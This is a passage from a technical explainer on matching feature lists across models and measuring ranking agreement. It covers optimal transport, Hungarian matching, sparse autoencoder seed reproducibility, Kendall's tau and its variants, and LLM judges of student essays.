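where $w_i$ and $v_j$ are the weights on the two lists. If the lists are equally long and all the weights are equal, the Hungarian pairing is a best plan, and the score is again 0.865. But suppose a1 has a weight of 0.7 and a2 has 0.3, while b1 and b2 have 0.5 each. The best plan sends all of a2's weight to b1. Then a1 fills the remaining 0.2 of b1 and all of b2, which makes it 29% matched to b1 and 71% matched to b2. The score is 0.3 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.85, or about 0.87.

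Researchers often add an entropy penalty, which spreads each feature's weight over more partners and makes the plan easier to compute. But with the penalty, a list compared with itself no longer gets a perfect score. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) corrected for this when they compared sparse autoencoders on two topics. The correction changed the estimated difference between topics very little at moderate penalties, but removed about 75% of it at the largest penalty they tried.

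The matching assigns all of a feature's weight to features in the other list, so even a feature with no real counterpart gets partners. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore also define the fraction of a feature's weight that goes to sufficiently similar partners.

### Precision, recall and F1 for lists

Researchers who want the share of features in common, rather than an average similarity, can count the matches whose similarity passes a cut-off. With Model A's list as the reference, recall is the number of matches divided by the length of A's list, and precision is the same number divided by the length of B's list. Their F1 score simplifies to twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the lists.

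If Model A and Model B each list five features and three match, precision, recall and F1 are all 60%. If Model B lists ten features and three still match, recall stays at 60%, precision falls to 30%, and F1 is 40%. Reporting precision and recall separately is useful because two lists of five that share two features also have an F1 of 40%.

A version without a cut-off applies BERTScore's formulas to whole features instead of tokens. In the worked example, recall is 0.89 (the average similarity between each feature in A and its nearest neighbour in B), precision is 0.875 (the same average calculated from B to A), and F1 is 0.88. Like BERTScore, this version lets several features share one partner.

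### Long lists, cut-offs and joined lists

Longer lists tend to score higher even when they have nothing in common, because each feature's best match is chosen from more candidates. If the scores of unrelated pairs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, a feature's best match will average about 0.62 with five candidates, 0.69 with 20, and 0.75 with 100. One-to-one assignment reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

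Counting matches above a cut-off has the same problem. In their experiment on artificial cover letters, Arnaudo and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to match discovered features to planted properties. They treated the pairs it rejected as unrelated and set the cut-off at 0.406, the cosine that 95% of those pairs fell below. An unrelated pair therefore has only a 5% chance of passing. But if a feature has five unrelated candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 23%, and with 20 candidates it is 64% (assuming the scores are independent). Their experiment has two safeguards against this. Each discovered feature can match only one property, and a property counts as recovered only if the letters' scores on the matched feature also correlate with that property. A study that takes nearest neighbours and looks only at descriptions has neither safeguard.

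For internal features, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every score with the score random vectors would get. When computing power was limited, the similarity between separately trained autoencoders could be within 1.5% of that baseline, even though the autoencoders already seemed to reconstruct the model's activations.

The level of the cut-off also matters, and its effect depends on the matching rule. In the worked example, the number of Model A's features that count as shared is:

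| Cut-off | Nearest neighbour | Greedy | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.87 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.89 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.89, the Hungarian algorithm finds no shared features, although one pair in the table scores 0.90. This is because the researcher applied the cut-off after matching. Removing pairs below the cut-off before matching would recover this pair.

Joining each list into one string and comparing the strings with BERTScore can hide disagreements, because a token in one feature can match a token in a different feature. Suppose one model describes an essay's main features as "positive tone, weak evidence" and another as "weak tone, positive evidence". The models disagree about both the tone and the evidence, but the score will be close to 1 because both strings contain the same words. (It won't be exactly 1, since each token's vector depends on its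 context.) Comparing the features one at a time would show the disagreement, because no feature on one list shares more than one of its two words with any feature on the other. A score for the joined strings also doesn't show which features the lists share.

### When one list splits what the other merges

If Model A lists "organisation" and Model B lists "paragraph order" and "transitions", one-to-one matching can use only one of Model B's features. The other counts as missing from Model A's list, even though the two lists describe much the same qualities. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both features with "organisation" and counts full agreement. But it would also count full agreement for a list that repeated "organisation" in ten different wordings, so researchers who allow several features to match the same one should first remove near-duplicates within each list.

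When a broad feature in one list is split into several narrow ones in the other, optimal transport divides the broad feature's weight among the narrow ones. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse an idealised case for sparse autoencoders, in which the narrow features are never active at the same time and together cover the same inputs as the broad feature. They weight each feature by its energy, the average square of its activity. The transport plan should then give each narrow feature a share of the broad feature's weight equal to its share of the energy.

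The cosine between the activity of the broad feature and that of a narrow one is the square root of this share. If the broad feature splits into two equal parts, each part has a cosine of 0.71 with the whole, and if it splits into four, each has a cosine of 0.50. With a cut-off of 0.7 on activity, both halves would therefore match the broad feature, but none of the parts would match after a split into thirds.

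Sometimes a specific feature activates in place of a general one, which researchers call absorption. For example, an autoencoder might have one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", and the general feature might stay inactive on "lion". Suppose a second autoencoder has a general feature that activates on all words that start with L, including "lion". If "lion" accounts for 20% of that feature's energy, the ideal plan assigns 80% of its weight to the first autoencoder's general feature and 20% to the "lion" feature.

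Real features match less neatly. In one example from Suvorikova and colleagues, two autoencoders trained on the same small story-writing model each had a feature that was most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the plan sent 98.75% of the first feature's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second feature's weight. By this measure, the first feature is almost contained in the second, which a single cosine couldn't have shown. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that such fractions depend on the documents and the entropy penalty, and don't establish that two features have the same meaning.

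Feature lists written by language models have no activity to measure, so using this method would require substitute weights, such as how often each model cites a feature. A simpler option is to count separately the pairs that match a broad feature with a narrower one, and to report the overlap with and without them.

### Autoencoders that differ only in their random seed

The most thorough tests of matching rules come from research on internal features, where a list can have tens of thousands of entries. These studies mostly compare vectors instead of descriptions. Each feature in a sparse autoencoder has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction the feature adds when the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations. If two autoencoders are trained on the same layer of the same model, their vectors lie in the same space,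 so researchers can compare them by cosine similarity without an embedding model.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched their features with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same counterpart and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

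Only 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Training more autoencoders helped only a little. With nine seeds, about 35% of an average autoencoder's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The cut-off of 0.7 had some basis in the data, because the cosines fell into two groups, one high and one low. Many of the unshared features also seemed meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy. Because the algorithm had to give it a partner, it was matched with a feature for single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words.

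The 42% figure is specific to this setup. The overlap fell when the autoencoders had more features and rose when they trained for longer. It was also higher for an older type of autoencoder, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders of that type had found overlaps above 90%.

The choice between nearest neighbours and the Hungarian algorithm made almost no difference. Paulo and Belrose matched essentially the same share of features with either rule. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules in a larger study of 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2. The sets of features they matched were nearly identical, with an overlap of 0.978 (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one).

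This probably doesn't carry over to lists of described features. The vectors in these studies have hundreds of dimensions, and a feature with one close counterpart rarely has a second. Descriptions of essay features are much more similar to one another, since they share a topic and often a sentence structure, so several features can easily have the same nearest neighbour, as in the worked example.

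Weighting the features can matter more than the choice of matching rule. Suvorikova and colleagues tested whether five autoencoders agreed less on stories about families than on stories about animals. With transport weighted by energy, the difference was clear, at about 15 standard errors from zero. With equal weights it was 1.5 standard errors, and with the Hungarian algorithm 1.1, neither distinguishable from chance. Nearest neighbours gave 6.9. The methods measure somewhat different quantities, so these numbers don't show which is best, but a researcher using only the Hungarian algorithm would have concluded that the topic made no clear difference.

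### Features that recur only as a group

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how often each feature reappears when the seed changes. An average feature had a counterpart in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies used different models and numbers of features, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors.

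The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they covered nearly the same subspace (a smaller space within the full space of activations) in every run. This is possible because different sets of directions can cover the same space. For example, north and east can together describe every point in a field, and so can northeast and northwest, yet no direction in one pair has a cosine above 0.71 with a direction in the other. In four dimensions, two sets of directions can cover exactly the same space while no cosine between them exceeds 0.5.

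Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. They trained autoencoders on mixtures of 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. This shows that crowding into a small subspace is enough to make features unstable, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

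Removing unstable features also did much less damage to the autoencoder's reconstruction and to the language model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them. A matching score that counts every feature equally therefore understates how much useful content two autoencoders share. However, a feature's description may not reveal whether it is unstable. Autoencoders trained on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights produced mostly unstable features, but many features still got descriptions that scored well.

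### What counts as the same internal feature

Two features can be alike in their decoder vectors, in the inputs on which they are active, or in their effects on the model's output. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have identical decoder vectors but never be active together, or always be active together but have decoder vectors at right angles. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses another measure, comparing the 500 model states on which each feature is most active. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on outputs, alongside how many have a high cosine similarity.

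The strictness of the test can change the result enormously. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's method. The results for one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B were:

| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder matchings agree on the counterpart | Both cosines also exceed 0.7 |
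|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Depending on how strict the matching criterion is, an author could report that after 5 million tokens two thirds of the features had a consistent counterpart, or that almost none did. The stricter figure is the better guide to whether the features mean the same thing. In one matched pair with moderate cosines, for example, one feature was described as being about medical topics, particularly cancer, and the other as being about mathematical expressions and code.

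The looser figure may also be inflated. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same index number in both autoencoders. Each autoencoder has thousands of features, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. It suggests the autoencoders started from the same random weights. If so, many features may have been easy to match simply because they began as the same vector.

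### Letting a language model match the features

A language model can match lists of descriptions directly. It can match "grammar errors" to "grammatical accuracy" because they concern the same property, which embeddings handle poorly, and it can leave a feature unmatched without a numerical cut-off. This is practical only for fairly short lists, since two autoencoders with 32,768 features each have over a billion possible pairs.

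Arnaudo and colleagues used a language model to merge feature lists after embeddings worked poorly. In a comparison method for their cover-letter experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote 27 feature lists, each from a different sample of letters, and they then had to combine these into one. Merging features with similar embeddings kept every planted property only when the similarity cut-off was strict, which left too many near-duplicates for the list to be usable. GPT-5.4 instead merged the lists into 23 features, few enough to use. However, the letters' scores on these features tracked only 12 of the 16 planted properties, so GPT-5.4 may have merged some features that it should have kept separate.

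Their essay experiment used the same approach to compare four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models judged two collections of 100 student essays. One, called ELLIPSE, contains writing by English learners in grades 8 to 12. The other, ASAP 2.0, contains argumentative essays from grades 6 to 10, here about driverless cars. The experiment had five steps:

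1. Each judge compared 2,000 pairs of essays from each collection, with every essay appearing in 40 pairs. It chose the better essay and named the qualities that the winner had more of, with evidence and a one-sentence description for each. The prompt contained no rubric and no example qualities.
2. GPT-5.4 grouped each judge's phrases into features, leaving out phrases that the judge had cited fewer than three times.
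3. A statistical model gave every essay a score on each feature. It assumed that the essay with the higher total was more likely to win, so a feature on which the scores were widely spread had more influence on a judge's decisions.
4. A filter removed features whose scores were too uncertain, which left between 6 and 16 for each judge and collection.
5. GPT-5.4 grouped the remaining features across judges by meaning, with at most one feature per judge in each group. It could leave a feature on its own, and it didn't see any of the scores.

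The judges agreed far more on which features mattered than on how much each one mattered. On ELLIPSE, seven features appeared on the lists of at least three judges, and all seven concerned vocabulary, mechanics or organisation. On ASAP 2.0, eight features did, and all four judges had features for control of the thesis, coherent organisation, development of the argument, and control of sentences. The spread of scores for thesis control was almost the same for every judge, from 0.94 to 1.01, but for sentence control it ranged from 0.82 to 2.11.

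Some of the disagreement about importance may come from how sharply each judge separates essays in general. GPT-5.4 mini had the smallest spread on five of the seven shared features in ELLIPSE and four of the eight in ASAP 2.0, which looks more like a general tendency than a view about which features matter. In both collections, the largest spreads belonged to features that only one judge had found. The shared features therefore exclude some of those that most influenced individual judges.

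The number of shared features also depended on the filter. When Arnaudo and colleagues made it stricter, the judges' ELLIPSE lists went from 9, 9, 9 and 7 features to 6, 6, 6 and 7, and the number shared by at least three judges fell from seven to five. A filter can also hide agreement, as when vocabulary counted as shared by only three judges on ELLIPSE because the filter had removed DeepSeek's version.

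The minimum of three citations had a similar effect. A preliminary run with three judges used a minimum of five, which made features look less widely shared than they were, because some judges spread their citations over many different phrases. Lowering the minimum was reasonable, but Arnaudo and colleagues chose three after seeing how the minimum affected agreement.

### When one model does all the grouping

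GPT-5.4 grouped the features twice, first within each judge's list and then across the lists. By the second round, it had written every feature's name and definition. Two judges who used different language could therefore end up with similar-looking features, and the final comparison was partly between GPT-5.4's summaries of the judges' comments. GPT-5.4 also decided how broad each feature should be. If it tends to divide essays into thesis, organisation, argument and sentences, it may have sorted all four judges' comments under those headings.

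The instructions guarded against some of this. GPT-5.4 was instructed not to aim for a particular number of groups or force features together, and a program checked that every feature ended up in exactly one group. The rule that each group can contain only one feature per judge is less helpful, because it assumes that the first round of grouping left no duplicates and can't represent cases where one judge splits a feature that another keeps whole. If one judge had "organisation" and another had "paragraph order" and "transitions", at most one of the narrow features could join the broad one.

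GPT-5.4 did the grouping for both collections, yet the two collections produced different features. This is the best evidence that the groups reflect more than the model's own habits. Arnaudo and colleagues attribute the difference to the essays, but the prompts also differed. They asked the judges to assess English proficiency in ELLIPSE and the quality of an argument in ASAP 2.0. A judge might well mention vocabulary when assessing proficiency and the thesis when assessing an argument, whatever the essays were like. Running both prompts on the same essays would separate the two explanations.

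Arnaudo and colleagues grouped features across judges with a single call for each collection, so the results don't show how much the grouping would change if the call were repeated. It would be easy to repeat the call with the features in a different order, or to have a model from another company do both rounds. Another useful check would be to add a few features from an unrelated task, such as judging cover letters, and count how often the model groups them with features of essays. A person could also group the ELLIPSE features by hand in about an hour, since the four lists contain only 34 features.

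## Kendall's tau between two importance rankings

Matching gives each shared feature a position on both lists, so a researcher can check whether the same features rank highest on both. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, which Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938.

### Concordant and discordant pairs

A pair of features is concordant if both rankings put the same feature first, and discordant if they put different ones first. With *C* concordant pairs, *D* discordant pairs and *n* features,

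$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The denominator is the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings.

The two essay-grading lists share four features if "paragraph order" counts as "organisation", and tau can compare only those four.

| Pair | Model A puts first | Model B puts first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
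| thesis, evidence | thesis | evidence | discordant |
| thesis, organisation | thesis | thesis | concordant |
| thesis, grammar | thesis | thesis | concordant |
| evidence, organisation | evidence | evidence | concordant |
| evidence, grammar | evidence | evidence | concordant |
| organisation, grammar | organisation | grammar | discordant |

Four pairs are concordant and two are discordant, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

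A tau of 0.34 means that the two models agree on 67% of pairs. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which tests whether small experiments with training data predict the results of large ones, shows that tau is twice the share of agreeing pairs, minus 1. It reports the share because readers find it easier to interpret.

The number of discordant pairs is also the fewest swaps of neighbouring features needed to turn one ranking into the other. Model B's ranking becomes Model A's after two swaps, thesis with evidence and organisation with grammar. Each swap changes tau by 0.33 with four features but by only about 0.01 with 20. With four features, the nearest possible values to 0.33 are 0 and 0.67, so the second decimal place means very little.

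### Ties and tau-b

If a model scores importance in whole numbers, say from 1 to 5, some features will probably get the same score. Suppose the two models score the shared features like this:

| | Thesis | Evidence | Organisation | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Model B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

A pair that is tied in either ranking is neither concordant nor discordant. Here four pairs are concordant, none is discordant, and each model has one tie. The original formula, now called tau-a, gives 4/6, or 0.67. But it still counts tied pairs in the total, so a ranking with ties can't score 1 even when compared with itself. Tau-b corrects for this:

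$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_A)(N - T_B)}}$$

*N* is the number of pairs, and $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking. In the example, tau-b is 4/√(5 × 5), or 0.80.

Some researchers break ties instead, which can change the result a lot. Tau is 0.33 if they keep the order of the original lists, 0.67 if they break ties alphabetically, and 1 if they break them in whatever way favours agreement. A study with whole-number scores should therefore report tau-b, or at least explain how it treated ties.

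Tau-b is the cosine similarity between two vectors, one for each ranking, as Vigna explains in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014). Each vector has one number per pair of features: 1 if the first feature ranks higher, −1 if the second does, and 0 for a tie. If a model gives every feature the same score, its vector contains only zeros and tau-b is undefined. If only one ranking has ties, tau-b can't reach 1. With four features and a single tie in one ranking, the maximum is 0.91.

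### Spearman's rho

The main alternative to tau is Spearman's rho, which measures how far each feature moves between the two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between feature *i*'s two positions, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In the essay example, every shared feature moves by one place. The squared rank differences add up to 4, and rho is 1 − 24/60, or 0.60. Tau for the same two rankings is 0.33, so a rho from one study and a tau from another can't be compared directly.

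Spearman's rho squares the differences in rank, so one long move lowers it more than several short ones. Suppose a model ranks five features, a second model moves the last feature to the top, and a third reverses the first three features and swaps the last two. The second and third rankings each have four discordant pairs with the first, so tau is 0.20 for both, but rho is 0 for the second and 0.50 for the third. Rho is a reasonable choice if a large disagreement about one feature matters more than small disagreements about several, but tau is easier to explain.

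Neither measure depends on how far apart the scores are. If one model scores four features 0.91, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.10, and another scores them 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.10, no feature's score differs by more than 0.02. Tau is still 0, because the top three features are in reverse order. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is above 0.99. When many scores are close together, a researcher should look at the scores before concluding that two models disagree.

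### How little a short list can prove

Two models that ranked features at random would still agree to some extent by luck. For unrelated rankings without ties, tau has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

| Features | Standard deviation of tau | Smallest positive tau significant at the two-sided 5% level | Pairs that must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.49 | none | – |
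| 5 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 34 of 45 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 126 of 190 |

For short lists, you can easily check these figures by counting. Four features have 24 possible orders, and 9 of them would give a tau of at least 0.33 with Model A's ranking. Agreement at least as strong as in the essay example would therefore arise by chance more than a third of the time. Even a perfect match wouldn't be significant, because 2 of the 24 orders, or 8%, are either a perfect match or a perfect reversal.

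Five features can be ordered in 120 ways. The probability of a perfect match or reversal by chance is 2/120, or 1.7%, so a perfect match is significant at the 5% level. A single swap between neighbours lowers tau to 0.80 and raises the two-sided p-value to 10/120, or 8.3%, which is not significant. A tau of 0.80 is significant in a one-sided test, with a p-value of 4.2%, and that test would be defensible if the researcher had decided in advance to test only for positive agreement.

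A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the models disagree, since a short list provides little evidence of either agreement or disagreement. Longer lists and averaging over separate tasks both help. If two models each rank five features on 25 unrelated tasks, the standard deviation of the average tau under chance is about 0.08, compared with 0.41 for a single task. Studies with more than two rankings of the same items can average tau over the pairs of rankings or use a related measure called Kendall's W, but the pairs aren't independent because they share rankings.

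A significant tau shows only that the rankings are probably related, which is unsurprising for two models both trained on a great deal of text about essays.

### Swaps at the top and at the bottom

Tau gives a swap between the first and second features the same weight as a swap between the 19th and 20th. This is a problem when a researcher plans to use only the top few features.

Vigna shows how badly tau can mislead on a very long list by ranking about four million English Wikipedia pages in several ways. The top 20 pages by number of incoming links and the top 20 by PageRank, a score that also depends on where the links come from, have 18 pages in common. But tau between the two full rankings is only 0.75, because the order of millions of obscure pages is mostly noise. Two other measures, closeness and harmonic centrality, have a tau of 0.92, yet their top-20 lists share no pages. The harmonic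 list starts with the United States and the United Kingdom, while the closeness list starts with a rural district in Iran and includes a greatest-hits album.

Moving the last item to the top of a list of *n* items gives a tau of 1 − 4/*n*. Lombardo (2025), in *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients*, did this to a ranking of about 1,400 films and still got a tau of 0.997. The changed ranking would be much worse for someone who wanted a film recommendation.

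Top-weighted measures reduce this problem by giving more weight to the first positions. One version of Vigna's weighted tau gives position n a weight of 1/n. A pair's weight is the sum of its two features' weights in both rankings. If two rankings of five features differ only in the order of the top two, that pair has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1, or 3, out of a total of 18.27 for all pairs. The weighted tau is 1 − 2 × 3/18.27, or 0.67. If they differ only in the order of the bottom two, it is 0.90.

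Vigna also describes several alternatives. AP correlation, by Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, treats one ranking as the reference. For each feature in the other ranking except the first, it computes the share of higher-ranked features that are also ranked above that feature in the reference. It then averages these shares and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. Iman and Conover replace ranks with Savage scores and then compute an ordinary correlation. For five features, the scores are 2.28, 1.28, 0.78, 0.45 and 0.20, so the gap between first and second place is four times the gap between fourth and fifth.

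| Measure (five features) | Top two swapped | Bottom two swapped | Last moved to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Weighted tau | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| AP correlation | 0.50 | 0.88 | −0.04 |
| Correlation of Savage scores | 0.63 | 0.98 | −0.06 |

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the weighted tau to compare which internal components matter most in a general-purpose model and a medical one. It calls plain tau a poor choice when the top of a ranking matters most. But the weighted tau depends heavily on the order of the top few components, which may be nearly tied. In the general model, the top two components have the same accuracy, 75.52%, and in the medical model the top four are within 1.5 percentage points of one another.

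Some weighted measures also don't average zero for random rankings. In Lombardo's film example, a random ranking had a plain tau of 0.02, but a version of weighted tau that multiplies the items' weights gave −0.28, and steeper weights gave −0.53. A reader would mistake either weighted score for real disagreement. Lombardo therefore rescales such measures so that random rankings average zero, which changed the two scores to 0.00 and 0.02. The additive version in the worked example doesn't need rescaling because it already averages zero over all possible orders.

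There is no single correct set of weights. Henzgen and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Weighting by Tying*, object that many weighted measures commit the user to one fixed scheme and that most lack desirable formal properties. Their alternative, scaled gamma, lets the user specify how much each difference in position matters. A researcher could also use this freedom to pick weights that give a high score, so they should choose the weights before comparing the rankings.

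### Labels such as "moderate"

Researchers often attach verbal labels to ranges of tau. For rankings of 11 items, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *From "Help" to Helpful*, call a tau of 0.40 to 0.60 moderate, 0.60 to 0.80 good, and 0.80 or more very high. Vigna cites a stricter convention, in which two rankings are equivalent above 0.9 and considerably different below 0.8. Two rankings with a tau of 0.75 therefore have good agreement under the first convention but are considerably different under the second. Even the stricter convention can mislead, since it would treat the two Wikipedia rankings with no top-20 page in common as equivalent because their tau was 0.92.

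The labels also don't transfer to lists of other lengths or to other measures. With five features, about 24% of random orders have a tau of 0.40 or more, so chance would often produce "moderate" agreement. With 20 features, fewer than 1% do. On the same scale, the essay rankings would have low agreement by tau (0.33) but good agreement by rho (0.60).

Giving the number of features and the share of pairs in the same order is more informative than describing the agreement with an adjective. From "four of six pairs", readers can easily see how little evidence there is.

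### Six measures from research on explanations

Krishna and colleagues based six measures on the kinds of disagreement that data scientists had described to them. Of the 25 people they interviewed, 21 relied on the set of top features, 19 on signs and 18 on order. Sixteen checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. Four of the measures use the top *k* features of each explanation, and two use a set of features the user selects.

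| Measure | What it calculates | Essay lists | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top *k* that both lists contain | 0.80 | order and direction |
| Rank agreement | share of the top *k* in both lists at the same position | 0 | direction, and how near the other positions are |
| Sign agreement | share of the top *k* in both lists with the same direction | 0.60 | order |
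| Signed rank agreement | share of the top *k* in both lists with the same position and direction | 0 | how near the other positions are |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's rho for the selected features | 0.60 | direction, and features outside the selection |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of selected pairs in the same order | 0.67 | direction, and how far features move |

The first four figures use the top five features, and the last two use the four features that appear on both lists. Rank agreement is 0 because no shared feature has the same position on both lists, although none moves by more than one place. Sign agreement is lower than feature agreement only because the two grammar features point in opposite directions. Reversing one of them would raise sign agreement to 0.80.

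Feature agreement also depends a lot on *k*. For the essay lists, it is 0 for the top feature alone, 1 for the top two, 0.67 for the top three, 1 for the top four and 0.80 for the top five. Reporting only one value of *k* could therefore make the same lists appear to agree completely or not at all.

All six measures ignore the magnitude of the importance scores. This was deliberate, because 24 of the 25 data scientists said scores from different explanation methods weren't directly comparable. But ranking features by magnitude can hide opposite signs. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two explanations have a rho of 1 when ranked by magnitude, but a Pearson correlation of −0.83 when the signs are included.

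The measures also have different chance levels. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features of explanations for a model that predicts reoffending from only seven features. Any two sets of five features from those seven share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.60, and random sets would average 0.71. By chance, pairwise rank agreement would average 0.50 and rank agreement 0.14. They found that feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be higher than the other measures, but some of that difference would appear even with random explanations.

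The methods disagreed more on a model that classifies news text, where each word is a feature. Rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rho of 0.90 when the features were patches of the image, while two other methods had a rho of 0.001 on individual pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the image regions affects agreement, which is plausible, but the two pairs also used different methods.

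Schwarzschild and colleagues trained models to make two explanation methods agree, and this also raised agreement between two other methods, LIME and SmoothGrad. Their pairwise rank agreement on housing data rose from 56% to 79%, equivalent to a rise in tau from 0.12 to 0.58. The researchers caution that more agreement doesn't by itself make a model more interpretable.

### What "importance" meant in three studies

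Even when the rankings in a study all contain the same items, "importance" can mean quite different things from one study to the next.

*LLM-Select* (Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar, 2024), an early study of importance scores from language models, used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2. Each model was given a feature's name and a prediction task, such as blood pressure and heart failure, and scored the feature's importance from 0 to 1 without seeing any data. On 14 small datasets, the study used Kendall's tau to compare these scores with six standard measures of importance, including SHAP, simple correlation with the outcome, and permutation importance, which is how much worse a predictive model performs when one feature's values are shuffled.

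These standard measures can disagree. A house's floor area in square metres and its floor area in square feet both correlate strongly with its price, but shuffling one of them hurts a model's predictions less if the model can still use the other. Jeong and colleagues found that the language models' scores didn't consistently follow any one of the six measures, though larger models' scores generally correlated more strongly with them. Choosing features by GPT-4's scores still worked about as well as standard methods that use the data.

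Asking the models to explain their scores didn't help much. GPT-3.5 gave the number of pregnancies a score of 0.6 for predicting diabetes. When asked for the calculation, it started at 0.5, added 0.2 for medical knowledge, and then "normalised" the 0.7 back to 0.6. Explanations from Llama 2 models often cited SHAP-style values or permutation importance, although the models had no data. The rankings also changed somewhat when the prompt asked for scores from 0 to 10 or from 8 to 24, though less for larger models. These models are now several generations old, so the correlations are mainly of historical interest, but a request for "importance" is still just as ambiguous.

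*Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (Motger, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) compares the importance of prompt features across five open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Motger and colleagues wrote 9,000 versions of a prompt for sorting software requirements into two types, and ran them on the five models. They then trained a separate statistical model to predict each language model's performance from 124 linguistic features of the prompt, such as sentence length and the share of conjunctions. The rankings are based on permutation importance in that statistical model, not on any ranking by the language models themselves. The five rankings were very similar, with a rho of 0.86 to 0.95 for each pair.

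With 124 features, however, a high rho doesn't require close agreement at the top. If two rankings agreed on which features belonged in the top, middle and bottom thirds but ordered each third at random, rho would average about 0.89. Features that were unimportant for all five models, including every measure of vocabulary variety, also raise rho. The number of tokens in the prompt was the most important feature for Llama 3 but ranked between 12th and 51st for the other four models. Someone who wanted to shorten prompts for Llama 3 would learn more from that feature's rank than from rho, which falls by less than 0.01 when one feature moves 50 places.

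Steigerwald and Albrecht had assessors rank outputs instead of features, and the ranking was by quality. Eleven language models wrote subject lines for 23 invented e-mails to a German counselling service. Five counsellors and four AI systems sorted the subject lines for each e-mail into good, fair and poor, then ranked them within each group. Tau between pairs of assessors ranged from 0.47 to 0.71:

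| Pairs of assessors | Mean tau | Pairs of items in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| two counsellors | 0.54 | 77% |
| a counsellor and an AI system | 0.54 | 77% |
| two AI systems | 0.68 | 84% |

The AI systems agreed with the counsellors about as much as the counsellors agreed with one another. The systems agreed more among themselves, but all four came from OpenAI, so this may not hold for systems from different companies.

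These figures are probably too high for subject lines in general. Agreement on the full set was below the usual threshold for reliable ratings, so Steigerwald and Albrecht kept only subject lines that at least six of the nine assessors had put in the same group. This filter removed 116 of the 253 subject lines and raised tau fairly directly, because two assessors who agree that one subject line is good and another is poor must rank them in the same order.

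The tau values of 0.47 to 0.71 are much lower than the rho values of 0.86 to 0.95 that Motger and colleagues found, partly because tau is usually smaller than rho for the same rankings. If the scores behind the rankings were normally distributed, a rho of 0.86 to 0.95 would correspond to a tau of about 0.67 to 0.81. The AI assessors' mean of 0.68 falls just inside that range.

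## Comparing rankings that contain different features

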